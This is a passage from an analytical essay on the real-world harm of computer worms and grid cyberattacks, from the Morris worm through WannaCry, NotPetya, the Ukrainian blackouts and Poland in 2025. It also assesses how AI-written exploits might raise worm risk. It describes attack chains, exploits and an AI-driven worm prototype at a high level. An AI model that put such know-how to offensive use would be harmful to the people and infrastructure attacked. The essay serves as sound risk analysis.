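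Princeton's main computer crashed. At Purdue, the machines were so slow that Spafford could not read his email, which included a warning about the worm. He suspected a hardware fault and asked for a restart. But the overload also exposed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis think people noticed it because it spread much faster than its author expected. A version that ran only one copy per machine might have gone unnoticed for longer.

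### The figure of 6,000 machines

Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet. The figure originated at MIT, where Eichin and Rochlis were at the time. On the evening of 3 November, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000. The 60,000 figure came from a presentation to internet engineers the month before. The 10% figure was "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied MIT's guess to the whole internet, and some then wrote that the worm had infected at least 6,000 computers.

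In *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that nobody had officially counted the infected machines. It also pointed out that other sites did not necessarily have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who had asked users across the internet estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's estimate that less than 5% of machines were infected also implies a total below 3,000.

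The lower range is probably closer, but it is also uncertain. According to one message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone accounted for more than 1,200. A total of several thousand is still possible, and "6,000" is best read as an early upper guess.

The cost is even less certain. *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), an article in a security trade magazine, gives figures of 6,200 computers and $96 million, and gets the year of the incident wrong. Cornell's commission rejected the $96 million figure as grossly exaggerated and self-serving. GAO reports that the Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million, and the Livermore laboratory put its own loss at $100,000, mainly in staff time.

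### How fast a worm grows

Later worms gave researchers enough data to measure growth directly. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, chose internet addresses at random and tried to break into whatever it found there. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread with the logistic equation, which biologists use for epidemics:

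da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *t* is time in hours. *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all of them are still clean. The factor (1 − a) slows the growth later, because more and more of the machines that a copy finds already have the worm. The solution is

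a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where *T* sets when the outbreak happens. At *t* = *T* the formula gives one half, so *T* is the moment when half of the vulnerable machines are infected.

For 19 July 2001, Staniford and colleagues fitted *K* = 1.8 and *T* = 11.9, which is just before noon in the central United States. With those values, the formula gives the following.

| Hours before or after T | Share of vulnerable machines infected |
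|---|---|
| 3 before | 0.4% |
| 2 before | 2.7% |
| 1 before | 14% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 after | 86% |
| 2 after | 97% |
| 3 after | 99.6% |

In the early stages, the number of infected machines doubles about every 23 minutes (ln 2 / 1.8 hours) and grows about sixfold in an hour, because each new victim starts infecting others at once. If the worm starts on one of roughly 300,000 vulnerable servers, it takes about four and a half hours to infect the first 1%, so the outbreak would still have looked small to an administrator who checked the total after four hours. The worm then needs only another two and a half hours to reach half of the servers.

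The equation does not include the total number of vulnerable machines, but that number affects *K*, because a random search finds targets more often when there are more of them. When Code Red started up again on 1 August, its code was the same, but the fitted *K* was only 0.7, so the doubling time had risen to about an hour. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had repaired many of the vulnerable servers, leaving a little under 40% of the earlier number.

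The model does not account for people repairing, disconnecting or cleaning machines during the outbreak, so its curve flattens only because the worm runs out of targets. It also fits the Morris worm less well than it fits Code Red, because the Morris worm took its targets from lists on infected machines and spread faster from machines it had infected several times.

### Slammer and Davis-Besse

Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread far faster. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and they thought the true number was probably considerably higher. Each copy sent itself out without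 waiting for replies, so only the speed of the machine and its connection limited how fast it spread.

In the logistic equation, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a *K* of about 290 an hour, compared with 1.8 for Code Red. At that rate, a worm starting on one of 75,000 machines would infect half of them in a little over two minutes. The real outbreak slowed down, presumably because so many copies were competing for the same connections. Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it was still too fast for people to respond effectively.

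The worm caused disruption through the volume of traffic and had no destructive payload. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected.

Some of that traffic got into the internal network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. By the usual account, it clogged the network, and for several hours the operators lost a computer display of the reactor's main safety readings. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the worm did not operate any of the plant's equipment. The incident therefore falls below even the mildest grade of physical harm, the interruption of a service. But it weakens the claim that essential equipment is out of reach, because the worm got into a nuclear plant's network by searching at random. Losing the display while the reactor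 was running would have been more serious, though operators would still have had other instruments.

### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

People who call these worms uncontrollable may mean that they spread faster than their authors intended, that they reached targets nobody had chosen, or that nobody could stop them. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

The Morris worm spread faster than its author intended, if the appeals court and Eichin and Rochlis are right about what Morris expected. But mistakes can also slow a worm down. The first version of Code Red, released about a week before the one that spread widely, infected few machines because a fault in the way it chose random numbers made every copy work through the same hundred lists of addresses. It is hard to say whether Slammer's speed was a mistake, because nobody has established who wrote it or what they wanted.

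Malware often reaches unintended targets, such as Davis-Besse and the tens of thousands of computers outside Iran that Stuxnet infected. The Morris worm also reached sites on the US military's unclassified network and several overseas. However, a worm that attacks every vulnerable machine it can find has no intended target in the ordinary sense. Its author should expect it to infect such machines, even though the consequences may be a surprise.

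The claim that nobody could stop the Morris worm has the least support. At about 6 a.m. on 3 November, some 13 hours after the worm appeared, a programmer at Berkeley sent out a repair for one of the flaws and a simple change that stopped the worm from installing itself. That evening, researchers at Purdue confirmed another easy way to block it, and Berkeley published further repairs. According to GAO, most sites had got rid of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release. Monitors recorded the last attempted infection in early December. University programmers did most of the work, and government staff played a small part. The programmers relied mostly on personal contacts, and the difficulty of coordinating their work was one reason for the founding of CERT, a US emergency response centre.

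Morris contributed very little to stopping the worm. He telephoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 that first morning with three steps for stopping it. The message was stuck at a relay computer for 20 hours and reached MIT's main campus system on Saturday morning, when the outbreak was largely over. Morris knew better than anyone how the worm worked, but he could not halt the copies or get advice in time to the people fighting them.

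Many sites disconnected from the internet, and Eichin and Rochlis agree that complete isolation was very effective at stopping the worm. But it also delayed repairs, because isolated sites could not receive them by email and some had been passing on mail for others. Sites that switched off only their mail were worse off, because the worm could still get in by other routes. Berkeley and MIT stayed connected throughout and were able to work together to take the program apart.

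Code Red stopped spreading at midnight Universal Time on 19 July, as its author had programmed it to, but by then it had found most of the vulnerable servers. Some infected machines had the wrong date, however, and they kept spreading the worm until 1 August, when it was programmed to start again. It was still returning every month when Staniford and colleagues published their paper the following year, and they could not explain why it grew stronger each time. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, stopped on 1 October 2001 as programmed.

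Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, but the machine could be reinfected until its owner fixed the flaw. Network operators also blocked the type of traffic it used. These measures came after the worm had reached most of its possible victims. If it had carried Weaver's hypothetical disk-erasing code, they would have come too late for many of those machines. Outsiders can sometimes stop a worm, as a security researcher did with WannaCry in 2017 by triggering a switch in its code, but this does not undo the damage the worm has already done.

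Authors have lost control of their worms, in the Morris case within hours, but none of these outbreaks shows that a worm can permanently escape everyone's control. Although copies survived for weeks or months on neglected machines, the outbreaks did not resist every effort to end them. Defenders' work was much easier because none of the three worms could find a new way in once people had repaired the flaws it used.

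The Morris worm damaged no physical equipment. GAO found no lasting damage, only lost computing time and the hours staff spent restoring machines. The computer experts it consulted thought that a few changes could have made the worm erase files or secretly alter them for weeks. Those changes would have made it a much worse attack on data, but to do what Stuxnet did, it would have needed a connection to machinery and instructions for misusing it.

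## Losses on a global scale: WannaCry and NotPetya

The third premise is that the harm can be large. The usual evidence is two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which stopped work at hospitals, ports and factories in many countries within hours. However, some of the quoted damage figures have very little evidence behind them.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines WannaCry and NotPetya in detail to estimate what AI might add to such attacks. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, which also produced the estimate of what a $100 billion blackout would involve.

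### The leaked exploits

By 2012 at the latest, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. It gave an intruder the highest level of control over a machine without needing a password or a click from the victim. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code, and the agency then used the exploit for spying for at least five years.

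A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, WannaCry appeared on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. Owners of Windows computers therefore had about two months to install the patch before WannaCry and three and a half before NotPetya, but many had not installed it. (Halstead and Righetti give this interval as "1–2 months" in one passage, which doesn't fit their own dates.)

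Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea, which may have been unable to make the tool it got from the leak. The leak's role in NotPetya is less clear. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya started work on it in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February, two months before the public did.

### WannaCry and its kill switch

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. Each infected machine searched its local network and random internet addresses for more machines to infect, much as Code Red had done, and the worm infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. The attackers could not tell which victims had paid, and their accounts received only about $250,000.

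Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to load a page at a gibberish web address, and it stopped if the page loaded. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address for a small fee, which prevented encryption on most of the machines that the worm reached afterwards. Some computers still lost their files because a firewall or internet provider blocked the address, so the worm couldn't load the page and went ahead with encryption.

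Nobody outside the group knows why its programmers included the check. Hutchins thinks the worm got out before it was ready, because its code had flaws. Halstead and Righetti also consider the possibility that the programmers wanted some control over the spread. If so, they chose a method that anyone else could also use to stop it.

### How NotPetya left Ukraine

The attackers behind NotPetya broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80% of Ukrainian firms, and distributed the worm through the program. From each computer with M.E.Doc, the worm spread through the rest of that organisation's network rather than searching the internet for victims.

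NotPetya spread between computers in two ways. It attacked machines without Microsoft's patch using EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit, EternalRomance. It also used a freely available tool to extract passwords from a computer's memory and logged in to other machines with them, so one unpatched computer could expose a network of patched ones. Once installed, it encrypted files and the records that Windows needs to start. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could have unlocked the data, so NotPetya was a wiper disguised as ransomware.

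The design should have kept most of the damage in Ukraine, and about three-quarters of the infections were there. But some foreign companies had Ukrainian offices connected to their head offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk, for example, had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Ukrainian operation. The worm also reached firms in Russia, which Halstead and Righetti think its developers had not foreseen. Like Stuxnet's developers, they had set limits in advance, but their limits worked much less well than Stuxnet's.

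### What stopped working

The physical effects came through ordinary office computers. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals lost the systems staff used to locate containers. The ships and cranes were undamaged, but gates stayed shut and lorries queued outside. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, helped by luck. A power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline shortly before the attack, and that server held the only surviving copy of the records needed for the restoration.

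NotPetya forced the American drug company Merck to halt production. Merck later borrowed doses of its vaccine Gardasil from a US government stockpile, partly because of the stoppage. At Chernobyl, staff shut down Windows computers and measured radiation on the site by hand. WannaCry led English hospitals to cancel appointments and turn some ambulances away. It also led Renault to stop work at several car plants.

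| Case | Worm | Effect | Grade of physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | NotPetya | Port terminals could not handle cargo normally | Interruption of a physical service |
| Merck | NotPetya | Drug and vaccine production stopped | Interruption of a physical service |
| Chernobyl | NotPetya | Staff took radiation readings by hand | None, since monitoring continued |
| English hospitals | WannaCry | Cancelled appointments, diverted ambulances | Interruption of a physical service |
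| Renault | WannaCry | Car production stopped | Interruption of a physical service |

None of these cases clearly reached the second grade, damage to equipment. A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya had wiped a tenth of the country's computers and that half of those were beyond recovery. It is unclear whether he meant the machines or their data, but he probably meant the data, because a wiped computer normally works again once someone reinstalls its software, as Maersk's staff did thousands of times.

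### The ten-billion-dollar figure

The usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article. The article does not explain how the total was calculated.

The economist Crosignani and colleagues made an independent estimate in 2023. They added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine that NotPetya had hit, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the results of these companies' customers with those of similar companies that had no affected supplier. The customers had lost about $7.3 billion in revenue, four times as much as the direct victims. Together, the losses came to $9.1 billion.

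That is close to the White House figure, but the study left out Ukraine and all governments. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including Ukraine would raise the total to about $17 billion in today's money. But the revenue a customer loses often goes to a competitor or arrives a few months later when deliveries resume, so the cost to society may have been much lower than the sum of the companies' losses. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

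A second method gives a much lower figure of $2.6 billion worldwide. It starts from the estimate by Ukraine's finance minister that the damage came to 0.5% of the country's annual output, or about $560 million. Spread over an estimated 500,000 infected computers, that is about $1,100 each. Halstead and Righetti raised this cost for richer countries in proportion to income per head. They rightly trust this result less than their first. In the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary calculations". The 500,000 figure comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the machines he had seen while helping victims.

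One set of estimates puts global losses on the order of $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry. The WannaCry range has even weaker support than the NotPetya figure. Its lower end is extrapolated to the whole world from losses of about £6 million in English hospitals. A different way of scaling published hospital costs, given in a footnote to the estimates, produces a range of $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

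The figures for older worms are less reliable. A widely used list of cyber losses, which the researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled from public claims, puts losses at $65 billion for SoBig, a 2003 email worm, and $67 billion for MyDoom, a similar worm from 2004. If those figures were right, NotPetya would be minor by comparison. Halstead and Righetti do not believe them, and neither does Johansmeyer, who chose the highest claim for each event to show that even those imply less risk than people suppose. The sources do not explain their methods, and some were consultancies that may have gained from alarming figures. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For Melissa, a 1999 email worm, one source gives more than $1 billion, while its author's plea agreement put the damage at more than $80 million.

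The number of infected machines is also a poor measure. The ILOVEYOU email worm reached about 50 million computers in 2000, roughly 75 times as many as NotPetya.

### The route to 100 billion dollars

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes could have made either worm about ten times as costly as NotPetya was. WannaCry could have lacked its kill switch, and NotPetya could have used EternalBlue to spread across the internet. They estimate the cost of such a worst case in four ways.

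| Starting point | Assumption | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's growth | The worm keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya's cost to Ukraine | Every economy loses 0.5% of its output | $408 billion |
| Computers lost in Ukraine | 5% of the world's 2 billion computers need replacing at $500 each | $25 billion as published |
| Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | Ransomware spreads by email to between 250,000 and 613,000 companies | $85 billion to $193 billion |

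The third estimate contains an error. Five per cent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, which would cost $50 billion at $500 each, twice the published figure. The correction doesn't change the overall argument, since the paper already treats this estimate as too low because it counts only the price of new computers.

The first estimate assumes that nobody had installed Microsoft's patch, so WannaCry could have infected any of some 400 million computers. It also assumes that infections would have kept doubling at the same rate, even as the worm ran out of computers to infect. The logistic equation that Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red accounts for this slowdown. With the same early doubling time, it gives about 22 million infections after eight more hours, compared with 24 million under steady doubling, and about 205 million after 13 hours, compared with 444 million. However,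 the slowdown would have come too late to keep the damage below $100 billion. At the estimate's cost of roughly $8,700 per computer, the damage passes that level at about 11 million computers, which the worm would have reached in under seven hours.

The estimate depends on what people would have done in those hours. Companies could have disconnected their networks and installed the patch, as some did. Attackers can get around this by making the payload wait until the worm has spread widely, but this requires a more complicated program. Halstead and Righetti judge that the defenders' response makes damage above $200 billion less plausible.

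They lower the figure again because costs may grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers has probably stopped work already, and technicians who have learned to clean one machine can clean the next more cheaply. Losses in Lloyd's scenarios work out to only about $2,700 per infected computer. But costs could also grow faster than infections. Maersk could buy new computers and hire outside help because most other companies didn't need them that week.

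The $100 billion figure is thus a judgement about where several poor estimates roughly meet, as the paper more or less says. It also applies to conditions in 2017. Windows 10 resisted both worms, and many companies now have software that detects when a machine contacts hundreds of others. For a worm released today, the paper treats $150 billion as a rough upper limit.

### Elite exploits as the bottleneck

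If such damage was possible in 2017, the fact that nobody has caused it since needs an explanation. Halstead and Righetti argue that attackers lack "elite exploits". An elite exploit requires no action from the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives at least administrator control of the machine and works on more than 10 million systems.

Their best evidence is the timing of large worms. Lone hackers released one after another between 1998 and 2005, until email filters and automatic software updates made large outbreaks much harder to cause. Only two worms since 2009 have been of comparable size, and both followed the theft of the NSA's tools. Prices are further evidence, because brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an exploit of this kind and would pay far less if thousands of individual hackers could write one. A worm called EternalRocks, which appeared within about a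 month of the leak, used seven of the stolen tools. It carried no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it after the press reported on it.

There is also evidence against the claim. The exploits were freely available from 14 April, but no lone hacker is known to have turned them into a major destructive worm before the patches spread. North Korea's programmers had the exploit and still made elementary mistakes, so the rest of the work cannot be trivial. NotPetya also used stolen passwords to get into patched machines, and its attackers first had to break into a software company. It is hard to say how much less damage it would have done without EternalBlue. Russia could probably write such exploits itself and may have preferred to save its own for spying. If so, the leak spared Russia from using its own exploits, but Russia could have carried out the attack without the leak.

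Halstead and Righetti accept that a worm may not need an elite exploit, since it could combine many weaker ones or spread through popular websites. They leave out worms that adapt after release. Scientific American reports that researchers have built an AI-driven prototype of such a worm in an isolated virtual environment.

### The survey

To estimate what AI could change, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiply the chance that it could build a destructive worm by the chance that one of its members would want to release one within a year. If the result for class *i* is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack in the year is

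P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected cost of the first attack is its probability, P, multiplied by the likely damage. For states such as North Korea, the middle estimates are a 33% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, near certainty of managing the rest of the attack, and a 4% chance of being willing to attack. Multiplied together, these give about a 1.3% chance of an attack each year. Applying the formula to the middle estimates for all five classes of attacker gives about 4% a year. The two attacks since 2009 suggest about 13% a year.

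They then suppose that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the model without safeguards. If nothing else changed, the formula would add less than two percentage points, because they give such hackers only an 8% chance of building the rest of the worm. A large increase therefore requires AI to help with the rest as well, or to help better-equipped groups. They think AI is likely to help with the rest, since both tasks depend on general coding skill. In their model, AI of this kind raises the expected damage from the first attack by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

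They also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, including 8 experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including 4 experts. Participants read a 16-page version of the study that omitted the study's own estimates, and received about $700 on average.

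| Median estimate for 2026, first wave | No further progress in AI | AI that writes elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: the same | about 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all destructive worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The estimates in the lower half of the table may be unreliable. Destructive worms have cost on the order of $1 billion a year since 2009, and both groups' starting estimates were about ten times that. Halstead and Righetti call those starting estimates implausible and put more weight on their other methods. The groups agree that such an AI would multiply the risk by about three to five, but if they misjudged the present risk tenfold, they may also have misjudged how much it would grow.

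On some questions, Halstead and Righetti disagreed widely with the people they surveyed. They gave a 4% chance that at least one criminal or terrorist group of about ten skilled hackers would be willing to release a destructive worm in a given year, while the median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. Only four experts answered that question, so one person could have moved their median a long way. Halstead and Righetti add that they recruited experts who were easy to reach, that some had commented on drafts of the study, and that the respondents had no chance to discuss their answers. Nobody will be able to score most of the forecasts, because they concern a world in which AI had passed a particular test by the end of 2025.

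The survey was also out of date by the time it appeared. Both waves came before Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026. An earlier Claude model had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. The median forecasts for when AI would reach the level in the scenario were around 2030, though the summary and main text give different years. According to the paper, these forecasts now look too late. At the time of writing, no exploit Anthropic had reported for Mythos met all four of the paper's criteria, but the paper does not rule out that a freely available model of that strength would reach the level.

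### Reasoning from a near miss

The $100 billion estimate is an inference about how much worse a real disaster would have been if one detail had been different. Air-safety investigators reason in much the same way when two airliners pass 50 metres apart, but they can infer the harm more easily because they know what a collision does and how many people were on board. The WannaCry estimate is uncertain mostly because nobody knows how many more machines the worm would have reached before their owners disconnected them.

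The inference is also stronger when the change is small and somebody had a reason to make it. Leaving out WannaCry's check would have taken less work than including it. Letting NotPetya spread across the internet would also have been simple, but its creators were attacking Ukraine, and a version that spread everywhere would have done even more harm in Russia. An attacker with other aims might make that change, but the example gives little idea of how likely that is. Using a flaw that had no patch would be a bigger change. Halstead and Righetti themselves describe such a flaw as the scarcest and most expensive part of a worm, and the estimates of hundreds of millions of infected machines depend on having one.

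Chance both increased and limited the damage in 2017. Without that one copy of M.E.Doc in its Ukrainian operation, Maersk might have escaped altogether. Considering only the changes that would have added to the damage produces a worst case, which is what Halstead and Righetti say they are estimating. An estimate of expected loss would also have to weigh the milder alternatives.

Even the worst case would cause more of the same kind of harm. Neither worm contained instructions for pumps, breakers or cranes. In the mildest of the Lloyd's scenarios, $50 billion of the $59 billion in direct losses comes from lost production and consumption, and most of the rest from cleaning computers. Halstead and Righetti leave physical damage out of their study and think that causing it with a worm is very hard. The third premise therefore holds if "large" refers to money, since the two worms caused losses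 around the world. Their known physical effects were temporary interruptions to services, and the near-miss argument gives no reason to think that a worse outbreak would have broken machinery.

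## Interrupted power: attacks on electricity grids

Investigators have confirmed that hackers deliberately caused three blackouts in Ukraine, in 2015, 2016 and 2022. All three ended within hours. WannaCry and NotPetya also interrupted physical services, but as a side effect of disabling office computers.

### Breakers, relays and transformers

High-voltage lines carry electricity from power stations to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for the lines that supply customers. Substations also contain circuit breakers, large switches that stop the current when opened and let it flow again when closed. Control-room staff usually operate the breakers remotely, using software that also shows them the state of the grid, but a crew can drive to the substation and operate them by hand.

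Breakers also protect the equipment. A protective relay monitors the current and automatically opens a breaker if the current becomes dangerous, for example because a tree has fallen on a line. On the American grid, one common kind of relay system clears a nearby fault in about a twelfth of a second and a distant one in 1 to 1.5 seconds, according to PNNL, a US national laboratory. The longer times carry a higher risk of damage to large transformers. The Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* explains that dangerous currents can also melt power lines and, in rare cases, kill workers.

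An open breaker leaves the equipment intact, so the power returns once somebody closes the breaker. A burnt-out transformer is much harder to replace, because manufacturers take months to build a large one for a particular site and there are few spares. Hackers who can open breakers have therefore not shown that they can cause a long blackout.

### Three blackouts in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour of one another. The most detailed account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. The hackers had got in months earlier by emailing Word and Excel documents to office staff. The documents contained macros (small programs) that installed malware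 called BlackEnergy 3 if the reader agreed to turn them on. The hackers then stole passwords and used them to enter the control network. E-ISAC and SANS found no exploit in the attack.

They also found that the hackers had opened the breakers themselves, working remotely with the companies' own control software, rather than using malware to cut the power. Idaho National Laboratory counts roughly 53 affected substations. The hackers then used a wiper called KillDisk to erase control-room computers, and overwrote the software in the converters that connected the control rooms to the substations. At one company, they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

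The evidence for this attack is unusually good. The SANS analysts were sceptical when the Ukrainian government first blamed hackers, because companies often mistake ordinary faults for attacks. After reviewing malware samples and interviews with the operators, they gave the claim their highest credibility score.

The second blackout came on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The Slovak security company ESET later identified the malware, known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE. Industroyer could send commands to substation equipment in the equipment's usual communication formats, so nobody had to operate the controls by hand during the attack. It was the first malware to cause a blackout "semi-autonomously", in the words of *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), although people had first broken into the network and installed it. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), a report by the industrial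 security company Dragos, expresses high confidence that Industroyer caused the outage. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) is slightly more cautious, describing it as malware "reportedly used" in the attack.

The size of the 2016 blackout is hard to establish. Dragos doesn't say how many customers lost power, and the figure of 225,000 in some accounts is from the 2015 attack. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, says that the substation lost about 200 megawatts of load, around a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, but it is a weak source for such a specific figure.

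In April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers tried and failed to cause another blackout with a new version of Industroyer. CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, covers the attempt in its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). An attack that October succeeded with much simpler tools. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023), Proska, Wolfram and colleagues describe how the hackers ran their own commands through a legitimate program that was already part of the control system. Proska and colleagues worked for Mandiant, a security company that helped the victim. They attribute the attack to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group that Dragos also links to the two earlier blackouts.

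The power went out on the day Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. The hackers may have had their commands ready up to three weeks earlier, which suggests they were waiting for a particular moment, but Proska and colleagues lack the evidence to say the hack was coordinated with the strikes. The strikes also make the hack's damage hard to measure. Nathan Brubaker of Mandiant said in The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) that his company could not separate the hack's effects from everything else that was happening. However, Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again* reports that the outage lasted 90 minutes to two hours.

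| | December 2015 | December 2016 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the breakers opened | Hackers used the control software remotely | Malware sent the commands | Hackers' commands ran through the control system's own program |
| Extent | About 225,000 customers of three companies | One substation, perhaps 200 megawatts | Several substations, customers unknown |
| Duration | Up to 6 hours | Just over an hour | Perhaps 90 minutes to 2 hours |
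| How the power returned | Crews worked by hand | Crews closed breakers by hand | Not public |
| What stayed damaged | Converters and wiped computers | Wiped control computers | Wiped office computers |

The 2015 attack also had the longest aftermath. Dragos reports that some places went without automated control for about a year, although their customers had electricity again the same day. The converters count as damaged equipment because the hackers made them unrecoverable, but they only carried signals, and the grid could supply power without them.

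Greater automation did not make the blackouts bigger. The manual attack reached 53 substations, while Industroyer, the most automated, affected only one. The comparison is slightly misleading, because Industroyer's operators had tried to do much more.

### The attempt to damage equipment in 2016

Industroyer included a tool for disabling a type of Siemens protective relay that had a known flaw. ESET described the tool in its original analysis, but it attracted little attention until 2019, when Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, re-examined the attack. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* summarises his findings.

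Slowik thinks the blackout was only the first stage. Industroyer opened the breakers, then wiped the computers that showed operators what was happening, and finally tried to disable the relays. To restore power quickly, crews would have closed the breakers by hand without being able to see the state of the grid. If this had caused a dangerous current, the relays would not have cut it off, and it could have damaged the transmission equipment. Stuxnet's pressure attack also disabled a protection system, but Stuxnet created the dangerous conditions itself.

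The attempt failed because the relay tool had errors in its code. The hackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. Slowik argues that if everything had worked, the blackout would have been wider than the one in 2015 and could have lasted for months.

The surviving code establishes that Industroyer tried to disable the relays. The hackers' purpose is inferred from that code and the order of the steps, and Dragos itself describes physical destruction as their "most-likely intention". Slowik's explanation is plausible, since it is hard to see why they would disable relays on lines that had already lost power unless they expected somebody to reconnect them. But they may only have wanted to give the repair crews more to fix.

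The claim that the blackout could have lasted for months is much weaker. Slowik acknowledges that the equipment had other safeguards and that disabling the relays might not have caused any damage. Damage would also have required a dangerous current while the relays were disabled. In its 2017 report, Dragos expected an Industroyer attack to cause outages lasting hours, or possibly a few days, even if hackers used it at several sites at once. The 2016 attack is therefore evidence that somebody probably tried to destroy grid equipment with software, but not that the attempt could have succeeded.

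### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published the following month by Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

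At the farms, the hackers destroyed the software on the controllers that connected each site to the regional grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. The hackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. CERT Polska calculates that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

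Much of the destruction seems to have been automated and rather crude. The process went through the devices on a network in order of their addresses and stopped at the first one where it failed. The hackers also relied on very weak security. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords, and staff could log in to the sites over the internet without two-factor authentication.

At two Polish sites, the hackers deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and would not restart. An attempt to disable relays with Industroyer in 2016 had failed. Equipment at the Polish sites may have been without some of its protection for a time, although the farms kept generating.

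At the large heating plant, security software detected and blocked a wiper. Someone had been studying the plant's computers, particularly its industrial control systems, since at least March 2025. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group carried out the attack at the end of the year, but it thinks the pattern suggests one group working over a long period.

In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that hackers had also attacked a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which briefly interrupted its production of electricity. The operators responded quickly, and the heating stayed on. The outage qualifies the February report in Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) that the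 hackers had failed to affect the generation or distribution of energy.

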